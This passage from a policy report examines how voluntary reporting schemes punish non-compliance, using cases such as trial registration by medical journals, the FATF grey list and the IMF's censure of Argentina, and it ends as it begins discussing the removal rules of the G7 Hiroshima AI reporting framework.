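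The American Chemistry Council now has nearly 1,200 member facilities under outside audit. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and greenhouse gases per unit of activity by 14%. As with the reductions of the 1990s, we can't tell whether the scheme caused these cuts without figures for comparable non-members over the same years.

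### Warnings in private

The Principles for Responsible Investment is a scheme for investors that the United Nations helped to start in 2006. For years a signatory could stay on the list by paying its fee and filing a report, however little the report contained. In 2018 the organisers began requiring each signatory to have, at a minimum, a responsible investment policy covering more than half of its assets, staff to carry it out and oversight by senior management.

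The organisers then warned well over a hundred signatories, about a tenth of the membership, that they fell short of the requirements. They didn't publish the names, and they gave each signatory some guidance and two years to meet them. In 2020 they removed five signatories. Most of the others had met the requirements by then, and some had left or merged with other firms.

This is much closer to a working threat than the Compact's mass removals, in which thousands of members drifted away. Privacy probably helped, because a firm that admitted a gap and fixed it suffered no public penalty. That meets Kaplow and Shavell's condition that firms should be punished less for owning up than for being caught. But secrecy also let clients keep trusting the logo of firms that the organisers knew were below standard, and outsiders couldn't check whether the organisers treated a large bank as strictly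 as a small fund.

The requirements were also easy to meet, since an asset manager can write a policy in a few weeks and appoint someone to oversee it. The warnings therefore show that investors will do modest work to keep a label they use to win clients. Finding out whether they then invested differently would take data on their portfolios.

### A government that left the next day

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative is a voluntary scheme for countries with oil, gas or minerals, and more than 50 take part. Companies disclose what they pay the government, the government discloses what it receives, and a committee of officials, companies and campaigners in each country oversees the reports. The initiative periodically validates each country against its standard, checking the quality of the reports and whether campaigners can question them freely. A country that does badly gets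 a list of corrections and can be suspended and eventually delisted.

In 2009 Azerbaijan became the first country to pass the initiative's validation, and it went on publishing reports. But from 2013 the government tightened its laws on campaign groups and froze the bank accounts of several, including some that worked on oil revenues. The initiative downgraded Azerbaijan in 2015 and later gave it a list of changes to make. On 9 March 2017 the board decided that the government had not done enough and suspended the country. Azerbaijan left the initiative the next day.

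Azerbaijan had been submitting its reports, so a rule like the Compact's would not have affected it. The initiative had tested its conduct and asked for a change that an authoritarian government could regard as a danger to itself. Azerbaijan left rather than comply, like Harrow with the more expensive filter and Canada under the Kyoto Protocol.

Before the suspension, campaigners had hoped that Azerbaijan would fear losing its loans. It was building a gas pipeline to Europe with money from international development banks, some of which supported the initiative. Yet within about a year of its departure, two European public banks had approved large loans for the project. Europe wanted the gas, and the banks had not made membership a firm condition. The government may have guessed that the banks would lend anyway, in which case the threat was never credible.

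The suspension didn't free the campaign groups, and it ended the one committee in which they had a formal right to question officials about oil money. But if the board had not acted, Azerbaijan would have kept its certificate of openness while silencing the people who were supposed to check its figures, and other governments under review would have noticed. The board gave up a member to protect the meaning of the label. Whether that was worth it depends mostly on how those other governments behaved afterwards, which nobody has measured well.

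Some former members rejoin, and some members leave without having been penalised. Niger left in 2017, shortly after the initiative suspended it over its treatment of campaigners, and came back in 2020. Gabon lost its membership in 2013 and rejoined in 2021. The United States was not under suspension when it withdrew in November 2017, saying that the standard conflicted with American law. Twitter, now X, left the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation in 2023. To win back former members, a scheme has to keep its label valuable, which is a reason not to relax the standard whenever a member threatens to leave.

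## What happened when medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials?

Medical researchers depend on journals to publish their work and can't leave them as easily as Azerbaijan left the transparency initiative. In 2004, a small group of editors used that dependence to make researchers declare which trials they were running.

The editors wanted to stop unfavourable results from disappearing. More than half of all clinical trials are never published, according to Viergever and Li (2015), in *Trends in global clinical trial registration*, and trials that found a benefit are more likely to be published. If 20 teams test a useless drug, one may well get a favourable result by chance, and that may be the only result doctors read.

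A published trial can also mislead. Researchers are supposed to choose one main measure of success in advance, called the primary outcome, such as deaths within 30 days. If the drug doesn't reduce deaths but patients report less pain, the researchers can write the paper as though pain had been the primary outcome. They can also leave out harms. Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018), in *Registration of published randomized trials*, give the example of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. Evidence linked it to heart attacks as early as 2000, but the article on the main trial omitted findings on heart safety, and the drug stayed on sale until 2004.

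### A condition for publication

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, announced that its journals would no longer consider unregistered trials. Any trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to be in a public register before the first patient joined. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. The entry had to include the treatment, the eligibility criteria, the target number of patients and the primary outcome.

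*Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007), the editors' own review, points out that the policy bound only 12 journals, though many others copied it. The policy did not require anyone to post results, but the editors removed one obstacle to doing so by promising that a summary of under 500 words in the register would not count as earlier publication, which can disqualify a paper.

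Sponsors have to register a trial before they know how it will turn out. A company that hopes for good results registers so that it can publish them, and the entry stays on the public record if the results are bad. Not publishing then looks suspicious, because readers know that the trial took place and can ask what happened to it.

### The summer of 2005

*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports a 73% rise in the number of trials on the largest register, which the US National Library of Medicine runs. The total went from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October, and new entries peaked around the journals' September deadline. The number of organisations registering trials almost tripled, from 667 to 1,969.

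The table leaves out purely observational studies, which the policy didn't cover.

| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

US law can't explain most of this growth. Since 1997 it had required registration of some trials for serious or life-threatening conditions, but only those testing a drug under a federal permit for experimental products. In under five months, companies' entries for studies without such a permit rose from 77 to 1,348. Their entries for studies with a permit rose from 2,010 to 3,516, though the law may already have required some of those.

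Public anger over Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil is a better rival explanation, since it came shortly before the policy. Zarin said in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that the outcry made people see why registers mattered, but that entries surged only once the editors announced their policy. Registrations peaked at the deadline, which supports this view. The scandals probably made it easier for the editors to act and harder for companies to object.

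Viergever and Li found 3,294 new trial registrations worldwide in 2004, 15,752 in 2005 and 23,384 in 2013. Because medical research also grew over those years, they compared registrations with the number of articles about trials. Registrations rose from 12 for every 100 articles in 2004 to 53 in 2005. Some of that jump came from a backlog of older trials being registered to meet the deadline, but the increase lasted, with an average of 61 registrations per 100 articles from 2005 to 2013.

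Other causes contributed to the later growth. In 2007 Congress extended the American registration requirement to most trials of regulated drugs and devices beyond the earliest phase, and North American registrations peaked again in 2008. The editors also widened their own rule in July 2008 to include early safety trials, so that peak cannot be attributed to the law alone. In India and Japan, registrations rose markedly only after local measures to encourage and enforce them. A threat from a few English-language journals may matter less to researchers who mostly publish elsewhere.

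### What the entries contained

Because a trial can be registered with almost no useful information, Zarin and colleagues checked two fields that help hold researchers to their plans.

The "Intervention Name" field should identify the treatment. The register required an entry but could not require a useful one, and in May 2005 about 10% of companies' drug and vaccine trials had only a phrase such as "investigational drug". By October this had fallen to 2%. Four companies accounted for all the vague entries. Merck had been the worst, with vague entries in 120 of its 132 records, but by October it had only one in 184 records. GlaxoSmithKline still had vague entries in 21% of its records and Pfizer in 11%.

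The real improvement was probably smaller. The search caught only obvious placeholders, so an entry reading "antibiotic" or a company's internal serial number passed. Twenty-five of Merck's corrected records gained only a serial number, which an investigator can use to match a trial to a later paper but which is meaningless to a patient.

The "Primary Outcome Measure" field was optional for companies on the register, although the editors demanded it. Companies filled it in for 76% of the trials they registered between May and October. Pfizer completed it in 221 of 224 records, but Merck did so in only 9 of 46 and Novartis in 8 of 239. These differences suggest that companies often chose to leave the field blank. Some companies argued that stating outcomes early would reveal commercial secrets.

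Many of the completed primary outcome fields were too imprecise to check results against. Among 657 entries from the ten largest drug companies, 17% were vague, such as "tolerability", which researchers could later interpret to suit almost any result. Only 31% gave both a specific measure and a time, such as deaths from any cause at 30 days. Of all 1,001 records these companies had added, only about one in five had a primary outcome that an outsider could properly check.

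HealthDay reported that Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, singled out Novartis and Merck in an editorial for leaving fields blank in their registry entries. Merck replied that it was committed to registering all its trials from phase 2 onwards and had done so. Both could be right, because Merck could have registered every trial and still left fields blank.

To check whether the entries were accurate, Huić, Marušić and Marušić (2011), in *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, compared them with the published papers for 152 randomised trials that appeared in the committee's own journals between September 2005 and April 2008. At registration, 59 of the trials (38.8%) had nothing in the primary outcome field, though 48 of those gave the information elsewhere in the record. The published primary outcome also differed from the registered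 one in 59 trials, but that count includes outcomes entered in the wrong field, so it overstates how often researchers changed the outcome. The editors had said they would treat blank fields as inadequate, but they still published trials that had them.

### Trials that got through anyway

*Adherence to Prospective Registration Policy and Implications for Clinical Trial Endpoint Integrity* (Gopal, 2018) examined 486 trials that began after the policy took effect and were published between 2010 and 2015 in ten leading journals of American specialist societies. All ten journals endorsed registration, yet 47 of the trials (10%) were unregistered. Of the 439 registered trials, 99 (23%) were registered late, including 67 registered so late that their researchers could have looked at early results before stating their primary outcome.

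The unregistered trials reported favourable results 89% of the time, compared with 64% for the registered ones. Researchers who hadn't committed to an outcome in advance may have picked whichever looked best, or the gap could arise because unregistered trials with disappointing results never reached a journal. Either explanation would be a reason to trust an unregistered trial less. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 47 unregistered trials.

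Across medicine as a whole the record is worse. Trinquart and colleagues combined 40 earlier studies covering 8,773 published randomised trials in many specialties. About 53% of the trials were registered and, in the studies that recorded timing, only 20% had been registered in advance. The share registered rose from 25% to 52% between 2005 and 2015. Some of the trials began before the policy existed, but even among those that began after 2005, only about 65% were registered. A researcher who can't meet the leading journals' condition can usually find another journal that doesn't impose it or doesn't check.

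Late registration was also common on the register itself. According to Gopal's summary of *The Status of Trial Registration Eleven Years after the ICMJE Policy* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2017), nearly a third of trials registered between 2012 and 2014 were more than three months late, and nearly a fifth were more than a year late.

All these studies start from published papers or registered trials, so they miss any trial that was neither. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* avoids this problem by starting from the files of a Swiss ethics committee, which had to approve every trial in its area. Of the 473 trials approved between 2016 and 2020, 91.3% were registered, and 68.9% were registered before the first patient joined. Companies registered 86.3% of their trials in advance, and academic researchers registered 62.3%. These rates are much higher than those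 in the published literature, but Swiss law also requires registration, so they can't be attributed to journals alone.

The committee has kept its rule, which in one respect is stricter than American law. American law lets makers of medical devices keep a registration hidden until the product is approved, but ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* tells them to give up this option if they want to publish. It also warns that an ethics committee's approval does not replace registration.

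### A legal duty with unused fines

The 2007 American law also covered trial results, which the editors had not addressed. According to the National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), sponsors must post results within a year of the trial's primary completion date, even if they are unfavourable or the product never reaches the market. Some sponsors can delay for up to two more years while they seek approval. The detailed rules came only in 2016, and the duty took practical effect for results due after January 2018, according to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a project of Oxford's Bennett Institute that tracks compliance.

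The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year, for missing trial results. But TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* noted in April 2026 that the agency had never collected such a fine.

That month the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. On 30 March it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. A later count of how many posted their results would show how well a reminder works without a fine.

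Formal action is much rarer. FDA first sends a preliminary notice, then a notice of noncompliance, and can fine a sponsor that still hasn't corrected the problem 30 days later. In July 2026 the list on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page showed eight notices of noncompliance since April 2021 and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that FDA sent two more in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex. That makes ten notices in five and a half years, while more than 3,000 trials appeared to be overdue at once.

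A sponsor can therefore ignore the duty to post results until it receives a notice, which will probably never come, and then post them within 30 days. CITES members have a similar loophole. The regulator rarely sends notices, but they do seem to work. UAEM, a campaign group that wants wider access to medicines, calls them highly successful, and TechTarget reports that the biotech company Ocugen complied within the 30 days.

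Even so, about 70% of the trials have results on the register. Many sponsors presumably comply because the law requires it, and the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, can also withhold grants. Comparing this figure with the journals' registration rates can't show whether legal and funding pressure works better than refusing publication, because posting results takes far more work than registering and is due when a company may already have abandoned the drug.

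The law can also force companies to report results when journals can't. Ocugen's trial of a dry eye treatment had missed its main goals, and a company in that position may not want to publish. Acceleron, the first company to receive a notice, had published its results in a journal in 2019, but behind a paywall. It added them to the public register only after the regulator threatened a fine.

### Why the editors' threat worked

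Academic researchers need papers in good journals to win jobs and grants, and drug companies need them to persuade doctors. Registering a trial takes little effort. In the terms of the Harrow Dyes example, B was large and r was small, so even a moderate chance of refusal was enough to make registering worthwhile.

A few journals also controlled the most valuable publication slots. If one had acted alone, researchers could have taken their unregistered trials to an equally prestigious rival, and the journal would have lost good papers without any benefit. Because the editors announced the rule together, researchers could no longer do this among the top journals. They could still publish in less prestigious journals, where most of the unregistered trials appeared.

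An editor can look up a registration number and its date in a minute or two, so journals could easily reject unregistered trials. Comparing the registered outcomes with those in a long paper takes more time and some knowledge of the field, and journals did it much less reliably. The policy therefore did more to get trials registered than to ensure accuracy. It is harder to tell whether it made researchers more likely to stick to their planned outcomes and publish their failures, because there is little record of what researchers had planned in earlier, unregistered trials.

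A company that doesn't need journals loses nothing when they reject its work. It can publish its findings on its own website, as AI developers do with their safety reports, and no small group of editors controls access to its customers. An editor could still check in a minute whether the company had filed a report, but would have no submitted paper to reject if it hadn't.

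## When does an official blacklist or censure cause real losses?

Medical journals could refuse papers themselves, but many international bodies control nothing that a government needs and can only publish a judgement. Any losses then come from third parties, such as banks, shipowners and lenders, who respond by changing how they deal with the country. The best-studied example is a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

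### The grey list

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and it later added terrorist financing. It has about 40 members and cannot bind any country, though most other countries have promised through regional bodies to follow its standards. Members at first rejected a blacklist. They tried one in 2000 but suspended it after mixed results, as Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) recount in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*.

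The present system dates from 2010. Three times a year, FATF publishes a grey list of countries that have serious gaps in their controls but have agreed to close them. A separate blacklist covers countries that don't cooperate, and FATF has asked its members to take countermeasures against only two countries, Iran and North Korea.

The grey list relies on peer assessment as well as self-reports. Roughly every ten years, a team of experts from other governments and international organisations examines a country's laws, visits it and grades it against the standards. A country with enough failing grades becomes a candidate for the list but has some time to improve before being listed. The grey list is therefore good evidence of the effects a trusted list can have, but weaker evidence on whether a threat makes countries report honestly.

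Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks punish grey-listed countries even though FATF doesn't ask anyone to. National laws require banks to check who their customers are and to look harder at the risky ones, but largely let the banks decide who is risky. Regulators fine banks that get this wrong. These fines came to almost $2 billion in 2021, according to a later talk by Morse. A bank therefore wants a measure of risk that it can defend to its regulator, and FATF provides one for free.

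How much a country loses from being blacklisted depends on how much business it offers as well as on how bad its controls are. If a New York bank earns $400,000 a year from handling payments for a small country's banks, and the blacklisting would force it to spend $500,000 on extra checks, it will close the accounts. If the country is large and brings in $10 million, the bank will pay for the checks and keep the accounts.

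### Faster laws

The number of countries with strong laws against financing terrorism rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 six years later. Morse found that countries listed by FATF were eight times more likely than others to adopt such a law. After sixty months, almost all the listed countries had one, compared with about a quarter of the unlisted ones. Germany and Brazil, which FATF never listed, took longer than many listed countries.

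The usual selection effect can't explain this, because the countries that FATF went on to list started out behind. None of them had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20% of the countries it never listed, yet they later overtook the others. The comparison may even understate the effect of listing, since countries that legislated early to stay off the list count as unlisted.

It is less clear that lost money caused the rush to comply. A listing also itemises a government's failings and brings them to the attention of ministers who may never have heard of FATF. Passing the missing law is also one of the conditions for getting off the list. Morse's best evidence for a financial motive is that the countries that relied most on cross-border banking complied fastest. In several countries the banks themselves lobbied for stricter regulation, which banks seldom do. In the Philippines, the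 firms that handle money sent home by workers abroad also pushed for reform. Turkey's case is less clear because FATF also threatened to suspend its membership.

### How much money stays away

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of quarterly GDP when FATF puts a country on its gray list. For an economy that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, that is about $1.9 billion less foreign money per quarter around the time of the listing. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% of GDP or slightly more. The paper used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the list.

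The main difficulty is that a country in trouble may lose investors and fail its FATF review for the same reason. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 variables that might capture such reasons, far too many for an ordinary regression, so they used lasso, a technique that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find the variables that best predicted capital inflows and again to find those that best predicted a listing, then put both sets into an ordinary regression alongside the listing itself. Searching twice makes it harder to miss a variable that affects both, such as a country's credit rating.

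Their estimate probably overstates the effect of the listing itself. It covers the three quarters before and after the announcement, so it includes money that investors withheld while the review was under way. When Kida and Paetzold narrowed the window to one quarter on each side, the fall shrank to 4.8% of GDP. Only about 0.7% of their observations involve a listing. They admit the drop seems large, since only a quarter of the countries in their sample had a bigger quarterly decline during the global financial crisis. Their separate chart of flows around each listing shows inflows recovering soon after the initial fall.

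Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, tried to separate the effect of the announcement from that of the country's existing problems. One of their methods looks for a sudden break in inflows on the date FATF publishes its decision, since a country's underlying problems are unlikely to jump that day. Inflows dropped then by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of GDP. Their broader estimates put the fall at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same $100 billion economy.

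Collin, Cook and Soramäki used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other instructions, and found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments. Kida and Paetzold report that several earlier studies found little or no effect on bank lending, and that one study of Latin America and the Caribbean found that direct investment fell by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of GDP. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) found that listing was associated with harm mainly between 2008 and 2015. After February 2016, when FATF began adding only countries that had committed to a plan, some associations turned positive, so investors may have started to see a listing partly as a sign of reform.

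| Study | What it measured | Estimated effect of listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kida and Paetzold | All capital inflows, 2000 to 2017 | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital inflows | Down 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Collin, Cook and Soramäki | Number of payments received, 2004 to 2014 | Down 7% to 10% |
| Morse | Cross-border bank lending, 2010 to 2015 | Down about 15% |
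| Case-Ruchala and Nance | Bank lending, portfolio flows, direct investment and World Bank aid | No reliable effect |

The last two rows conflict directly. Missing data had cut the number of listed countries in Morse's main model from 47 to 10. When Case-Ruchala and Nance restored all 47 by dropping the control variables with missing data, the effect almost disappeared. For their final analysis, they also extended the data to 2020 and used a newer method for events that hit countries at different times. They found no statistically significant loss of any kind.

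That doesn't prove that listing is harmless, because their estimate for bank lending is compatible with anything from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, which includes Morse's 15%. Their interviews are stronger evidence against the market argument. Banks screen customers against dozens or hundreds of lists, and specialist firms sell them detailed profiles of individual clients. A group of large global banks vets other banks with a standard questionnaire of 107 questions, none about the grey list. With so much information about each customer, a bank has less need for a crude label on the whole country.

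On this evidence, some loss of inflows is likely, probably closer to Lagarda and Verastegui's figures than to the 7.6%. Case-Ruchala and Nance think the lists work mostly because officials believe a listing will cause losses. One official compared the prospect of a listing to "a gun to the head". But a threat that rests only on belief could weaken once finance ministries look at the evidence.

### Punishment that outlasts the offence

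When FATF removes a country from the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows come back, according to Lagarda and Verastegui. A bank that has closed its accounts in a country has to spend money to reopen them, and may decide not to. A country therefore has more to gain from avoiding a listing than from getting off the list later. If a listing costs it 10 a year and removal restores 5, avoiding the listing is worth twice as much as being removed.

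The banks' reaction can also hurt people who have nothing to do with laundering. Morse notes that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks may now have only one, which can charge more. For a time, no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Other banking regulations contributed to this retreat along with the grey list. FATF can't order a bank to return, whereas CITES can ask its members to resume trade on the day a report arrives.

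### Laws that nobody enforces

A government can pass a law to get off the list and then ignore the law. Nershi (2024) notes in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96% of states comply fully or largely with FATF's demand to criminalize money laundering. Yet a leak from HSBC's Swiss branch revealed that its bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers exposed banks and law firms that routinely broke the rules. Researchers who posed as suspicious customers found that many banks failed to screen them properly. Wealthy countries, including some that help write the standards, were among the worst.

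Such cases prove that the laws often fail, but they don't show whether laundering would have been worse without them. Nobody has good figures for how much money criminals launder. Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and Morse reports fewer and less deadly attacks after countries adopt comprehensive laws. She accepts that this may be a selection effect, because a government worried enough to pass the law is probably taking other measures too. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results concern financial flows, not whether laundering declined.

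FATF has responded by grading how well a country's system works as well as what its laws require. The round of reviews that began in late 2025 puts more weight on how well the system works. That should make it harder for a country to do well by passing laws alone, but it also gives assessors more room for judgement, and outsiders may trust a grade less if they can't see how the assessors reached it.

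### A white list for seafarers

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, keeps a "white list" of countries that have shown they train and certify seafarers to the standard of a 1978 convention, which governments tightened in 1995. A ship registered in one country often has officers with certificates from another, and the country of registration has to decide whether to accept them. It may in principle accept certificates from a listed country as valid, and it may turn away seafarers whose certificates come from an unlisted one.

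Shipping registries and shipowners have a selfish reason to pay attention to the IMO whitelist. An officer with a doubtful certificate is a safety risk, and an inspector in a foreign port may delay the ship. Registries and owners also have no practical way to inspect every maritime college in the world. Countries that send many workers to sea therefore have a lot to lose if they are removed from the list. In March 2019 the Philippine maritime authority publicly confirmed that the country was still on it (Cahiles-Magkilat, 2019, *Marina PH remains on IMO whitelist*).

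IMO's *International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers, 1978* describes how a country gets on the list. Each government first submits a self-report on the steps it has taken to carry out the convention. A panel of "competent persons" reviews it and gives its views to IMO's secretary-general, who reports to the Maritime Safety Committee, a body of member governments. The committee then confirms the country or leaves it off the list. Governments must also arrange periodic evaluations of their own training systems by people who don't run them, and send the results through the same process.

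IMO's first STCW White List had 71 countries. The expert panels had spent much of the previous two years on the submissions, according to Maritime Reporter's *71 Countries Make IMO's Initial STCW White List* (2001). The article called the procedure groundbreaking because IMO had never before had a direct role in how governments carried out one of its conventions. Marine Link's *STCW List of Confirmed Parties Expanded* (2001) reported that the list had grown to 102 states and one associate member by the end of November 2001.

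Critics say that nearly every country gets on the list. Its rapid growth doesn't prove that it is too lenient, because countries left off the first list had strong reasons to complete their paperwork or fix their colleges. The way countries stay on the list does more to undermine its credibility. In a later paper, IMO's secretariat compared the existing list with a stricter version limited to countries that had sent their follow-up reports on time. The stricter version left out countries whose reports were missing and others whose late reports the experts were still reviewing. So a country could stay on the main list for years after it stopped proving that it belonged there. When the Philippine authority gave its reassurance in 2019, it relied on IMO circulars from May 2016 and July 2017.

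The procedure also checks documents more than teaching. A panel can tell whether a country has the right laws, courses and examinations on paper, but it doesn't watch the country's officers steer a ship. The white list probably gets countries to file reports, at least the first one, and may have led some to reform. To measure its effect on training, researchers would need something like accident records for officers from countries that joined the list at different times. If almost every country is on the list, shipowners learn little from it, just as customers learn little from a label that careful and lax firms share.

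### How Argentina's inflation figures came apart

The IMF requires its members to supply economic statistics, and it treats a false figure as a breach of the same duty as a missing one. CITES and the Global Compact, by contrast, punish missing reports much more readily than inaccurate ones. Under the IMF's *Strengthening the Effectiveness of Article VIII, Section 5*, the managing director must consult a government before accusing it of inaccuracy, to find out whether it simply lacks the capacity to produce good data, and the Fund gives the government the benefit of the doubt.

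Argentina had competent statisticians, but in January 2007 its government took control of the national statistics institute, Indec, after inflation had become a political problem. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) describes earlier attempts to identify the shops whose prices the institute sampled. Analysts accused the government of understating inflation for political gain and to save money on debt whose payments rose with the official index. On 100 pesos of such debt, reporting inflation of 8% instead of 20% would save about 12 pesos in a year. Business Insider's *The IMF Has Put Argentina On The Road To The Worst Punishment* reported that the government also fined statisticians who published figures that contradicted its own.

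Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, checked Argentina's official inflation figures from abroad. From October 2007 to March 2011, software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the price of every product on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket each day. Cavallo grouped the products into the official categories, applied the official weights, and compared the result with the official index for the same kinds of goods. The online prices rose by an average of 20.14% a year, and the official index by 8.38%. Over the whole period, the online prices more than doubled, while the official index rose 35%.

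To check whether supermarket websites are a reliable guide to inflation, Cavallo ran the same test in four other countries. In Chile the online rate was 3.00% and the official rate 3.19%. In Venezuela the two rates were 27.43% and 29.38%. They also matched on average in Brazil and Colombia. Within Argentina, a second supermarket gave similar results, as did an index of goods under price controls and a basket of 45 basic foods. Dividing the online rate by three was the best way to reproduce Argentina's official rate.

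False inflation figures distort other statistics too. Statisticians subtract price rises from the growth in the value of output to measure real growth. Cavallo calculated that if prices across the economy had followed the online index, annual real growth would have been about 0.5% in early 2011, not the official 10%. The poverty rate would have been 25.9%, not 9.9%.

In the Harrow Dyes model's terms, Cavallo made p, the chance of detection, close to one. The government could fine a consultant in Buenos Aires, but it couldn't stop researchers at a university in Massachusetts from reading a supermarket's website.

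### From breach to censure

The IMF took much longer to act than independent economists did. Its board found Argentina in breach in July 2011, more than four years after the government took over the statistics institute. The board then asked for specific fixes, and in September 2012 it issued a statement of concern, an optional last warning. On 1 February 2013 the IMF announced a declaration of censure and set a deadline of 29 September (IMF 2013). The Fund had never censured a member before, according to Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*.

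If Argentina missed the deadline, the rules allowed the board to stop it from borrowing from the Fund, to suspend its votes after six more months, and to begin expelling it after another six. Bangkok Post's *Argentina to launch new inflation data method* reported that the economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, called the censure a "double standard" but said that a new price index would be in use from the last quarter of the year.

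Argentina had not made the repairs by the deadline. The board acknowledged this in December 2013, but it noted that Argentina was preparing a new national index and set a new timetable running to February 2015 (IMF, 2013). Argentina released the index in early 2014. The board found that the country had completed the first set of tasks by June and the second by December.

In December 2014, VCPost's *IMF says Argentina meets targets for more accurate data* (2014) reported that the new index was still well below analysts' estimates. Argentina had completed a list of tasks without producing a number that people believed. In June 2015 the IMF's board saw "material progress" but decided that Argentina had not fully complied, and gave the country another year (IMF, 2015).

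The threat was weak for two reasons. First, losing the right to borrow would have done Argentina little harm at the time, because it had repaid its debts to the Fund in 2006 and was keeping its distance. By January 2013 the regular review of its economy was 62 months overdue, according to IMF (2013). Second, lenders and investors had no particular reason to react. Many had distrusted the figures for years, so the censure mostly confirmed what they suspected, and no regulator would fine a bank for ignoring it. The grey list, by contrast, can change what a bank's own rules require.

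### What changed with the government

Mauricio Macri, who became president in December 2015, had made repairing the statistics institute a key election promise, according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina's improved inflation data passes IMF test*. The institute stopped publishing inflation figures while it rebuilt the index. In June 2016 it announced that prices had risen 4.2% in May. LatinNews reported that the old government's last figures, from October 2015, had put monthly inflation closer to 1%. Part of the jump was real, because the new government had let the peso fall and raised electricity and gas prices, but its willingness to publish such an embarrassing number showed that it was no longer hiding inflation.

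By August the board had accepted the revised growth figures, and on 9 November 2016 it lifted the censure. Christine Lagarde, the Fund's managing director, praised the "extraordinary efforts made by the new Argentinean administration" (IMF 2016).

The censure had been in force for about 34 months under the government that falsified the data and 11 months under its successor. In the first period Argentina produced a new index and completed many of the Fund's tasks, and the timing suggests that the Fund's pressure contributed. But Argentina did not produce credible inflation figures until a few months after an election, under a new government that wanted them for its own reasons.

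The censure may still have helped the reformers. It kept the false figures in the news, and it gave the new government a list of corrections to make and an official certificate to show investors afterward. The IMF's technical advice probably sped up the work. But a president who had campaigned on honest statistics would very likely have corrected them anyway, so the change of government looks like the main cause of the improvement in accuracy. With only one case, we can't measure how much the censure contributed. The Fund has kept the procedure, and its *Review of Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2024) applies it to a longer list of data.

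### Why outsiders act on one list and ignore another

A published judgement is most likely to cause a country losses when outsiders trust it, have their own reasons to use it, and can rely on someone other than the country to check the facts. The grey list meets all three conditions reasonably well. Shipowners have a reason to care about the white list, but its checks are mostly on paper and have not kept up with late reports. The censure of Argentina was based on excellent evidence, but few outsiders had anything to gain by acting on it.

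Outsiders' own interests are the hardest of these for an organiser to supply. National regulators, not FATF, gave banks a reason to act on FATF's list, by fining banks that dealt with the wrong customers. Without those fines, a bank that cut off a listed country would lose business to a less cautious rival. For the same reason, the Global Compact's "non-communicating" label could plausibly hurt a publicly traded company with watchful shareholders but not a small private firm. An organiser who wants others to punish therefore has to find people who would lose money, or get into trouble with their own regulator, if they ignored the list.

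## What can AI developers lose under the pledges they have made?

Many leading AI developers have made governments three sets of promises that have no legal backing. They made eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and a safety pledge at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and since 2025 some have reported under a G7 code of conduct. Only the G7 scheme has a rule for removing a company, and a removed company would lose only its place on a web page. Any heavier loss has to come from outsiders, as it does for a country on the grey list. The European Union's code of practice is a separate case because it has legal backing.

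### How the Hiroshima framework can remove a company

The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023 and adopted its code of conduct that December. The code lists 11 kinds of action for developers to take, such as identifying risks and reporting on them publicly, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The OECD opened the reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire, which had 39 questions in its first version, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. Companies that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire get a listing under the "HAIP Brand", with their name and logo on the OECD's website.

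The rules appear in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A company has to complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months, answer every question and attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The secretariat checks eligibility, completeness and links, but not substance. The OECD may take a company off the Brand page on any of four grounds:

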